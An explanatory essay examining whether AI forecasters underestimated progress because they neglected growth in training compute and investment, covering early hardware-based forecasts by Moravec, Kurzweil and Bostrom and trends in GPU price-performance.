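# Did Forecasters Underestimate AI Because They Neglected Growth in Training Compute and Investment?

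## What the compute-neglect account claims

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments) gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later reached on four benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Meanwhile, the computation used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year, much faster than the doubling every two years predicted by Moore's law, the usual yardstick for progress in computing.

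According to the compute-neglect account, forecasters expected AI to get the computing power that better chips would bring. Companies then spent more and more money, so models got far more computing power than that and reached milestones earlier than forecast. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, wrote that machine-learning experts and superforecasters "both seem to be massively underestimating future spending on training runs". Cotra was warning of another surprise to come, not explaining the misses of 2021 and 2022. Joy (2024), in a short blog post titled *Humans are struggling to understand LLM Progress*, applied the argument to past forecasts and suggested that people had underestimated progress partly because of "a missed estimate on how much money would get poured in".

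Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. Machine-learning experts surveyed in 2016 by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts overestimated progress in game-playing and robotics and underestimated it in language, as Cotra notes. Forecasters also overestimated 2025 results on at least one benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Compute neglect can explain this mixed record only if compute mattered more for language than for robotics, which is plausible but a separate claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work as well as people) had moved within five years from mid-century toward the near term. Nobody can score those forecasts yet,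 but a revision that large suggests that many forecasters came to think their earlier dates were too late.

### The basic terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Suleyman (2026) writes in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* that Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from the same year, performs 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at full speed would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3. Finishing in a month would have meant paying for more than a hundred of them, and in practice many more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

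In its strict sense, Moore's law is that the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing, as Sutton (2019) openly does in *The Bitter Lesson*, a widely read essay on the history of AI research. A better term for the loose sense is price-performance, the computing speed or number of operations that a dollar buys. The doubling times given for "Moore's law" in this literature range from 18 to 24 months, or growth of 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, a difference that matters little for what follows.

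Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put it at about threefold a year, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give a range of two- to sixfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If today's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today is equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on the concept, describes it as a simplification that leaves out important features of how methods improve.

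A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, size or data. With ten times the compute, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount. Bengio and colleagues report that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they stress that nothing guarantees it will continue beyond the range observed so far. The formulas also predict only technical scores, so a forecaster who knew the error of next year's model exactly would still have to guess whether it could write a decent history essay.

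### Why the growth rate matters so much

The whole account rests on one identity:

> training compute (FLOP) = spending on the run (dollars) × operations per dollar

Moore's law, in its loose sense, concerns only the second factor. Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that measures such things, has training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar rising 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch measures directly. (The match is a little lucky, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020.)

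"Spending" here covers both using more chips and using each chip for longer. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI estimates that each year chips became about 1.4 times faster, developers used 1.7 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.5 times as long. Some writers, including Astral Codex Ten, list the length of the run as a separate factor. Here it counts as spending, because using a chip for twice as long costs about twice as much.

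Over six years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 8-fold (2 × 2 × 2), while one that grows fivefold every year grows 15,625-fold (5⁶). AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes a similar comparison that OpenAI made in 2018. Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, whereas doubling every 18 months would have produced 12-fold growth.

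Forecasters need to get the date right. Suppose a milestone needs 15,625 times today's training compute and nothing else. It arrives in six years if compute grows fivefold each year, but in about 28 years if compute doubles every two years. Mistakes about exactly how fast chips improve matter little compared with that 22-year difference.

### Three errors that make a forecast late

That last calculation makes the account look stronger than it is, because it includes only compute. Genewein and colleagues divide the forecasting problem into how much compute will be available at what time, and how that compute will translate into capabilities. The second part involves two different questions, so a forecaster can go wrong in at least three places.

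According to the compute-neglect account, forecasters underestimated AI because their compute path, the amount of training compute they expected in each future year, was wrong.

The forecaster can also be wrong about what a given amount of compute will achieve. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in 2021, they wrote that substantial progress on it would need better algorithms "rather than just scale". Somebody could hold this belief about the returns to compute even if they knew exactly how much would be spent on future data centres.

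A forecaster can also misjudge algorithmic progress. Cotra seems to have done this in her 2020 forecast, which centred on the 2050s for AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten, she was fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%.

A hypothetical example shows how these errors compare. Suppose training compute actually grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a milestone arrives after exactly six years. The milestone then requires 15⁶, or about 11 million, times today's effective compute. The number of years a mistaken forecaster would predict is the logarithm of the total growth they think necessary divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth they expect.

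| The forecaster's mistake | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Expects training compute to double every two years | 11.2 |
| Thinks the milestone needs 100 times more effective compute than it does | 7.7 |
| Expects algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year | 8.7 |
| Expects compute to double every two years and algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year | 26.7 |

Assuming that compute grows only at the pace of Moore's law now makes a forecast five years too late instead of 22, because fast algorithmic progress makes up for much of the compute the forecaster leaves out. Overestimating the required compute a hundredfold makes the forecast less than two years too late, but a forecaster who thinks no amount of compute would be enough can be wrong by any margin.

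In the last row, two mistakes that separately produce errors of about five and three years together produce an error of almost 21 years. The share due to compute depends on which mistake is corrected first. Correcting the compute path first improves the forecast by 18 years, but if the algorithms are corrected first, the compute path accounts for only the remaining five. Neither order is the single right one, so anyone who says that compute neglect explains "most" of an error should say what they are holding fixed.

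The errors may also have a common cause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as a product of the compute that researchers spend on experiments:

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much experiments help. When both quantities grow at steady rates, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. A forecaster who expects half as many doublings of experimental compute should therefore expect half as many doublings of algorithmic efficiency too. If this is right, compute neglect explains part of the error in forecasts of algorithmic progress. But the model makes the strong assumption that compute is the only input, leaving out researchers' labour. The explanation also applies only to forecasters who reasoned this way, and Cotra did not,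 because the 2020 estimate rested mainly on a study of image classifiers.

Retrodiction can test any form of the account by rerunning a forecaster's own method with the true compute figures and checking whether it gives the right date. If the forecast is still late, something other than the compute path was wrong as well.

### Three versions of the account

People who say that forecasters neglected compute can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

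The simplest form of neglect is anchoring on Moore's law. A forecaster needs a rate at which computers improve and uses this one without considering how much developers will spend. Some researchers certainly do reason this way. Sutton complained that most AI research had proceeded as if computation were constant, but he explained its growth by its falling cost and did not mention budgets in that explanation. As late as January 2025, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in a quantitative study of long-run AI progress, attributed the growth of computing resources to Moore's law, roughly a doubling every two years. That may be a fair description of computing in general, but it describes the largest training runs poorly.

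Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now works at Microsoft, similarly argues that Moore's law would have predicted a threefold speed-up in training a certain language model between 2020 and 2023, while the actual speed-up was thirtyfold. But that comparison is between eight older chips and eight newer ones, so it mostly reflects better hardware and software. The next step, which used 256 chips and so required more spending, made training another 16.5 times faster.

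A text that gives a doubling time of 18 to 24 months for the compute available to AI, and derives its date from that, would support the anchoring version. A forecaster who had no compute path in mind counts against it, and so does one who knew about the faster trend and rejected it. Some forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did the latter. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes a team who calculated that the trend OpenAI had published would mean a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could pay. They were right about that trend. Their colleagues' spending forecasts were still too low, but "neglect" is an odd word for an error people made after calculating where the trend led.

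In a fixed-budget forecast, the forecaster considers both factors of the identity and may get the price of computing exactly right, but holds spending constant. The resulting compute path can look just like the one from anchoring, so telling the two apart requires checking the forecaster's reasoning for a stated sum of money that stays the same over the years. Hadshar's material contains a milder form of this: one team's lower estimates, including its median, started from what projects cost at the time and added "a modest multiplier". Forecasts that let budgets grow at a realistic pace and still predicted dates that were too late count against this version, which is why Cotra's matters so much.

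In the subtlest version of the account, a forecaster may expect budgets to grow but treat them as independent of how well AI works. Good results bring in revenue and investors, which pay for larger runs, which bring better results. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes the incentive to invest. It reports that revenue at AI labs has been tripling every year and, if that continues, will pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, about what the largest models of that year would require. Anyone who had asked in 2022 what AI companies could afford out of their existing budgets would have missed this feedback.

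If spending sped up after impressive results, and spending forecasts were accurate until those results but too low afterward, that would support the feedback version. Smooth growth is harder to interpret. Epoch fits a single fivefold growth rate to training compute for the whole period since 2020, both before and after the release of ChatGPT, and a forecaster could have extrapolated that trend without any theory of how investors behave. But the trend may have stayed steady only because revenue kept arriving. Bengio and colleagues expect growth in compute to slow substantially if the investments do not pay off. The forecasters' stated reasons are better evidence here than the curve. Those who wrote that companies would soon run out of money left out the feedback, although at least one XPT team included it, writing that as AI creates new value, more money will probably go into it.

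## What early hardware-based forecasts assumed about budgets

Long before anyone fitted a scaling law, people tried to date human-level AI by comparing computers with brains. The forecaster estimates how many operations a brain performs each second, picks a price for the computer that has to match it, and extends the trend in computing power per dollar until a machine at that price is fast enough:

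> years to wait = doubling time × log₂(speed of the brain ÷ speed the budget buys today)

Early hardware-based forecasts are a good test of the claim that people held spending constant, because each forecaster had to name a sum of money or at least a type of machine. The forecaster chooses this budget, whereas neuroscientists may one day settle the speed of the brain and engineers can measure the doubling time.

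The forecasters discussed here predicted when computers would be as fast as a brain. Such a computer could run a human-level mind if somebody already had the program. None of them estimated training compute, the number of operations needed to produce that program. They expected the program to come from robotics, neuroscience or ordinary engineering.

### Moravec's shrinking budget

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made hardware-based forecasts from the 1970s onwards, and the budgets they assumed shrank over time. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he put the brain at about a million times the power of a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. By then $1,000 bought a small machine not much weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. Moravec expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper over the next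 ten years, so $1 million would then buy the equivalent of a human brain. This budget was modest, since the largest scientific computers of the day sold for around $10 million.

Moravec had at first assumed a much larger budget. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short memoir of his forecasts, he recalled that in 1974 he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which would spend a few billion dollars and have a big enough computer in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s it was clear nobody would pay for that, so he switched to a supercomputer of the kind weapons laboratories bought, about 20 years away. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, and he turned to cheaper machines for his 1988 book, *Mind Children*.

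The memoir gives the price in Moravec's 1988 book as $10,000 and the date as 2020 or 2030. But according to a line in Atkins (1999), *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list post, the book gave two prices. A $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. The second machine is 10,000 times cheaper, or 13.3 halvings of the price, so the 20 years between the dates imply a halving every 18 months. By 1999 Moravec was predicting human-level machines by 2040, and somebody on the mailing list complained that he had pushed AI back by "ten to thirty years". The range is that wide only because the 1988 line contained two budgets with different dates.

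The best-known version is Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each. That comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

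The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought that supercomputers ten years later would be more than fast enough to match a human brain, but that nobwould tie up such an expensive machine to make "one ersatz-human" when real humans were cheap. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when their brains cost about $1,000. At the pace of the late 1990s, when computing power per dollar was doubling every year, that would happen in the 2020s. The two dates are well over a decade apart because they assume different prices for the machine, though both use the same estimate of the brain's computing power and the same hardware trend.

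Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's date for sufficient hardware moved from about 1984 to about 2030, mostly because he assumed a much smaller budget. Cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 reduces it by a factor of three million, which takes 21.5 doublings of price-performance to offset. His estimate of the brain's speed also rose a hundredfold, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which takes another 6.6 doublings. In 1974 Moravec took transistor prices to be falling a hundredfold every decade, or halving every 18 months. At that pace the 28 doublings take 42 years, 32 of them due to the smaller budget, which is close to the 46 years by which his date moved.

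### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec had good reasons to keep lowering the budget he assumed, because he had watched AI researchers move to cheaper machines. According to the book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998), they worked on $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, funded by lavish defence spending after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. By the 1990s, many used personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Until about 1990, all of these machines ran at roughly 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect.

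A dollar bought about 10,000 times more computing in 1990 than in the 1960s, but spending on computing for a typical AI program was about 10,000 times lower, so the amount of computing such a program used stayed about the same.

Moravec gave several reasons for the decline. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their funders, and military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. The number of research groups grew, which left less money for each. Researchers also got used to small machines, and some saw no need for bigger ones. Moravec recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Around 1990 the price of a machine stopped falling, and the computing power available to individual AI programs began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

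Computing power did not stall where somebody had a reason to pay for it. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines because the matches brought them free advertising. Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, thousands of times what other AI programs had. Moravec (2000) noted in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that weapons laboratories also upgraded repeatedly to new supercomputers while AI researchers made do with old hardware.

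All this is one roboticist's recollection, with prices rounded to powers of ten, but it is an early and clear recognition that budgets matter. Someone who had applied Moore's law to AI in 1960 and ignored budgets would have expected about 10,000 times too much computing power by 1990, which is the opposite of the error described in the compute-neglect account.

The missing computing power may also explain the slow progress of those decades, but this is less certain. The economist Robin Hanson questioned it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware came from chess, vision, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there. They worked instead in fields where they thought the problem was that programs lacked knowledge. Moravec replied that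 these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines.

### Kurzweil and Bostrom

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, popularized forecasts of what a $1,000 computer could do. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010 and that a $1,000 machine would reach it around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he gives the second date as around 2020. He assumed that computing speed per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was getting shorter. In a *Scientific American* article, *The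 Merging of Mind and Machine*, he also predicted that the $1,000 machine would arrive by around 2020.

Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil put growing expenditure into the mathematics. In his model, the knowledge of how to build computers accumulates in proportion to all the computing people do:

> W = C × ∫ N·V dt

In Kurzweil's model, W is knowledge, V is computing power per dollar, and N is spending on computation, which grows exponentially. V is proportional to W, so more spending produces better chips by adding to knowledge. But the model's output is still the computing power that a fixed sum will buy. Kurzweil never multiplied V by a growing budget for a single machine.

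Kurzweil's 2005 book lowered the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ and kept both the $1,000 budget and the date of around 2020. It does include growing spending in its argument for a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would transform society. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil assumed that the world's spending on computation would rise from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 10% a year in spending on every computer in the world.

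The philosopher Nick Bostrom started with the most expensive computers instead. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower estimate for the brain and 10¹⁷ as an upper one. With computing power doubling every 12 to 18 months, the world's best supercomputer would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom then allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines, "depending on how much funding is forthcoming". His web essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* follows the same steps. With a two-year doubling time, the best supercomputer would reach the upper estimate before 2019, and AI researchers would get access a few years later.

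Bostrom made the budget explicit in a 2000 postscript. He argued that the relevant quantity was how much computing a sum like $100 million would buy, because supercomputer builders were beginning to rely on more processors and the speed of one chip was no longer very informative.

| Forecast | Speed of the brain (operations per second) | Machine | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About a million PDP-10s | $1 million | About 12 months | Mid-to-late 1980s |
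| Moravec's 1988 book | 10¹³ | $10 million; $1,000 | About 18 months (implied) | Before 2010; by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 12 months | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Best supercomputer, roughly $100 million | 12 to 18 months | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024, plus up to ten years for AI researchers |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 12 months and shortening | About 2023 |

### How many years a bigger budget is worth

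Suppose a forecaster predicts when a $1,000 machine will reach a given level of computing power, but somebody decides to spend $100 million instead. If computing power rises in proportion to price, the larger budget immediately buys 100,000 times as much, or about 16.6 doublings. Chips would take about 25 years to deliver the same gain if their power per dollar doubled every 18 months, and about 33 years if it doubled every two years.

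| Budget in place of $1,000 | Doublings | Years gained at 12 months each | At 18 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10.0 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| $10 million | 13.3 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| $100 million | 16.6 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| $1 billion | 19.9 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

These effects are larger than those of most disagreements about the brain's computing power. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the peer commentary, thought Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too low. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by ten years. Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's, which moves the date by 11 years.

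A dollar spent on a large computer did not always buy as much computing power as a dollar spent on a small one. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. So for much of this period, an AI laboratory that suddenly received more money might have gained far fewer years than the table suggests.

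Moravec did a similar conversion in reply to Hanson, who had asked whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and the rest lost their jobs. In Moravec's model, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a workstation costing $100,000 a year starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would have enough computing power in year 20. Ten researchers with a $10 million-a-year supercomputer each would have it in year 14, although Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson answered that the model still needed a formula for how the rate of discovery depends on both researchers and machines.

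In this model, Moravec kept total spending on computing at $100 million a year in every scenario and varied how researchers divided it.

Moravec did consider a larger sum when David Villa, another commenter, suggested that a $20 million machine would be worth buying just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec thought it would cost at least hundreds of millions. He also preferred to wait, because computing power grew exponentially over time, while spending more bought "merely linear increases". Ten times the money does buy only ten times the compute in a single purchase, but budgets can also grow exponentially. Epoch AI found that training costs grew 3.5-fold per year, doubling in less than seven months, which is shorter than any doubling time these authors gave for computers. At that rate, $1,000 becomes $100 million in about nine years.

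### Whether the charge is fair

A fixed budget of $1,000 is a sensible assumption for estimating when human-level AI will be cheap, but it gives a date that is much too late for when such a system will first exist. Readers who remember only "$1,000 by the 2020s" can easily confuse the two dates. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom mostly kept the two questions apart. Moravec and Kurzweil both gave earlier dates for supercomputers, and Bostrom began with supercomputers.

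Moravec also argued for his choice of price, so it is hard to call it an oversight. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that an expensive computer produces only one artificial person. Elsewhere in the same paper, he suggested that supercomputers at a factory, with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, would process large training sets, and that the manufacturer would copy the resulting programs into huge numbers of robots. If a million robots use a program that took a $100 million computer to train, the computer adds $100 to the cost of each. An expensive computer can therefore be worth buying for training long before it is worth buying to run a single artificial person. Moravec did not take this into account when he set the date.

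Moravec also had reason to be cautious about funding in 1998. Budgets for AI machines had fallen for three decades and then levelled off, so assuming a constant budget was, if anything, a little optimistic given the past trend. He told Villa that hardly anyone expected enough of a payoff to invest, and that governments had already spent heavily on AI-type projects such as automatic translation in the 1960s, when the gap in computing power was too large for the money to close. He thought "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computing power, but expected this to speed up the work only somewhat. He also hoped that a mass market for household robots would attract investment "dwarfing any government program". This is the feedback between progress and investment, though for a different product, and he did not work out how it would affect his dates.

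Bostrom came closer to treating the budget as a variable. He wrote that AI researchers would get the best machines sooner if funding agencies recognized the potential of human-level AI. He also expected funding to increase once AI reached human level, because further improvements would then be so valuable. Since he expected the surge in funding mainly after that milestone, it could not bring the milestone forward. His budget assumption left less room for error than Moravec's, because going from $100 million to $1 billion is only 3.3 doublings, equivalent to five years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling. In a 2008 postscript, he noted that he had been presenting the case for early superintelligence, and that he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

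A larger budget brings AI forward only if hardware is the bottleneck. Moravec thought it was, calling computer power the "pacing factor" for AI. Bostrom's wild guess was that neuroscientists would know enough to supply the software by about 2012, so a bigger budget would have brought AI forward under his upper estimate of the brain's computing power, but little or not at all under his lower one. In Kurzweil's forecast, the $1,000 hardware arrives around 2020 and people largely master the software by 2029. Raising the budget to $100 million would not change the 2029 date unless more computing power also sped up software development, as it does when software comes from training. The criticism that forecasters assumed a fixed budget therefore applies most strongly to Moravec, although he had thought hardest about budgets. None of the three allowed the budget for a single AI project to grow year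 after year, as Cotra did in 2020.

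## How fast chips became cheaper for AI work

Moravec and Kurzweil expected computing power per dollar to double every year. They extrapolated from general-purpose computers, which run on central processors (CPUs). AI researchers have since moved to graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators, which do a narrow range of arithmetic very fast. A forecaster who tracked only CPUs could therefore have underestimated training compute even if they predicted spending correctly. If that explained most of the underestimate, the forecasters' main mistake would have been about chips rather than investment.

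### Why neural networks run well on GPUs

A computer training a neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The entries of the product don't depend on one another, so hundreds of simple cores working at once finish sooner than a few sophisticated ones. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used a desktop graphics card with 240 cores. The card did arithmetic with many of the transistors that a CPU uses for caches and control circuits.

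The card could also read its own memory several times faster than a CPU could, which matters because cores sit idle while they wait for data. But the link between the card and the rest of the computer was much slower. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and 99.5% of that time was spent moving data to and from the card. Raina and colleagues worked around this by keeping the network's parameters on the card throughout training.

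Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, later redesigned them for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. In 2016 Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 32-bit ones but take up half the memory and need less chip area to multiply. Neural networks mostly tolerate the rounding. In 2017 it added tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices directly. Each of the first tensor cores did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core.

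### The one-off gain from leaving CPUs

Raina and colleagues found that their GPU trained networks 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU, with the biggest advantage on the biggest networks. For a network with 45 million parameters, the GPU needed 29 minutes to process a million examples and the CPU needed more than a day. On networks that required many small matrix operations, the advantage was only about tenfold. (For other kinds of parallel work, careful tuning of the CPU code could shrink it to two or three times.)

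These ratios compare speed, but a forecaster needs to compare speed per dollar. In 2017 AI Impacts found that the cheapest of a few popular CPUs cost about $0.71 for each billion operations per second. The cheapest GPU of that year cost $0.03 for the same speed, according to AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). By these figures the GPU was about 24 times cheaper, but this overstates its advantage because the CPU figure comes from a benchmark and the GPU figure from a specification sheet.

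In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) at Google trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Cost fell by less than the 333-fold reduction in machines, because a machine with four GPUs costs more than an ordinary server. Coates and colleagues also used much faster network links, so chips don't account for all of the reduction.

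A gain of 10-fold to 70-fold per dollar seems reasonable, with 25-fold as a rough middle value. A 25-fold gain is 4.6 doublings, or about nine years of progress at one doubling every two years. Anyone forecasting in 2008 from CPU prices alone could therefore have been most of a decade too late.

The switch to GPUs could only happen once. Some of the leading image-recognition networks already ran on GPUs by 2012, so the switch explains little of the later growth in training compute. It explains none of the errors forecasters made in 2021 and 2022, when everyone who followed the field knew which chips AI companies were buying.

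### What counts as a better chip

Moore's law, strictly speaking, describes transistor counts, which are a poor guide to AI performance. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), transistor counts on AI chips doubled every 2.9 years, while peak speed at 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years. The gap can be much wider between two particular chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, points out that Nvidia's H100 had only 1.5 times as many transistors as its predecessor, the A100, and that the price per transistor rose. But the H100's peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic is about 3.2 times the A100's. Since system prices rose about 1.5-fold, a dollar bought roughly twice as much arithmetic, even though it bought slightly fewer transistors.

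Growth in peak speed alone overstates how fast chips became cheaper for AI work. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and found that peak 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.4 years. But launch prices rose by 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, doubling about every two years.

In practice, chips usually run well below their peak speed. The first program that Coates and colleagues wrote managed 300 billion operations a second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the network so that groups of neurons shared the same inputs, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that training runs typically reach between 20% and 70% of peak speed. One reason they fall short is memory bandwidth, the rate at which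 a chip can fetch data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8% a year, so work limited by memory gets cheaper far more slowly than one would expect from the headline figures.

Estimates of how fast computing becomes cheaper can depend heavily on the type of operation measured. From GPU prices in the years up to early 2020, AI Impacts estimated that computing becomes ten times cheaper every 17 years for 32-bit operations, every 10 years for 16-bit operations, and every 5 years for the combined 16-bit multiply-and-add that tensor cores perform. At those rates, it would take 51, 30 and 15 years respectively before a fixed budget could buy a thousand times as much computing.

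The third measure is closest to what AI companies use, but extrapolating it would have been risky. It covers only about five years, and tensor cores were introduced in the middle of that period. AI Impacts suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was "catching up" as designers devoted more of the chip to it, which can't go on forever.

### The measured trends

Forecasters who relied on CPU trends would have expected faster progress than GPUs delivered. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimated that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century, but much more slowly in the latest six to eight years. Economists' price data suggest that rapid CPU progress lasted longer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that consumer prices for Intel's processors fell by 42% a year from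 2004 to 2013. That fall alone would double what a dollar buys every 15 months.

The standard GPU study is Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), written for Epoch AI. They merged two datasets to cover 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the slower estimate because laboratories had been buying better GPUs over time, which can look like faster hardware progress. That slower estimate almost exactly matched the 2.5 years Cotra had assumed in 2020.

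| Source | Chips and period | Measure, per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Mostly CPUs, about 1990–2014 | Instructions or operations | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs, 2011–2017 | 32-bit speed | 3.0 to 4.8 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs, 2011–2020 | 32-bit speed | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs, 2015–2020 | 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 2.5 |
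| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit speed | 2.1 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | Speed adjusted for precision | 1.7 |

The estimates from AI Impacts are the outliers. Its 2020 series tracked the cheapest GPUs in shops, whose prices rose in 2017 when cryptocurrency miners bought them up. All the doubling times published since 2022 are between 1.7 and 2.5 years, close to Moore's law.

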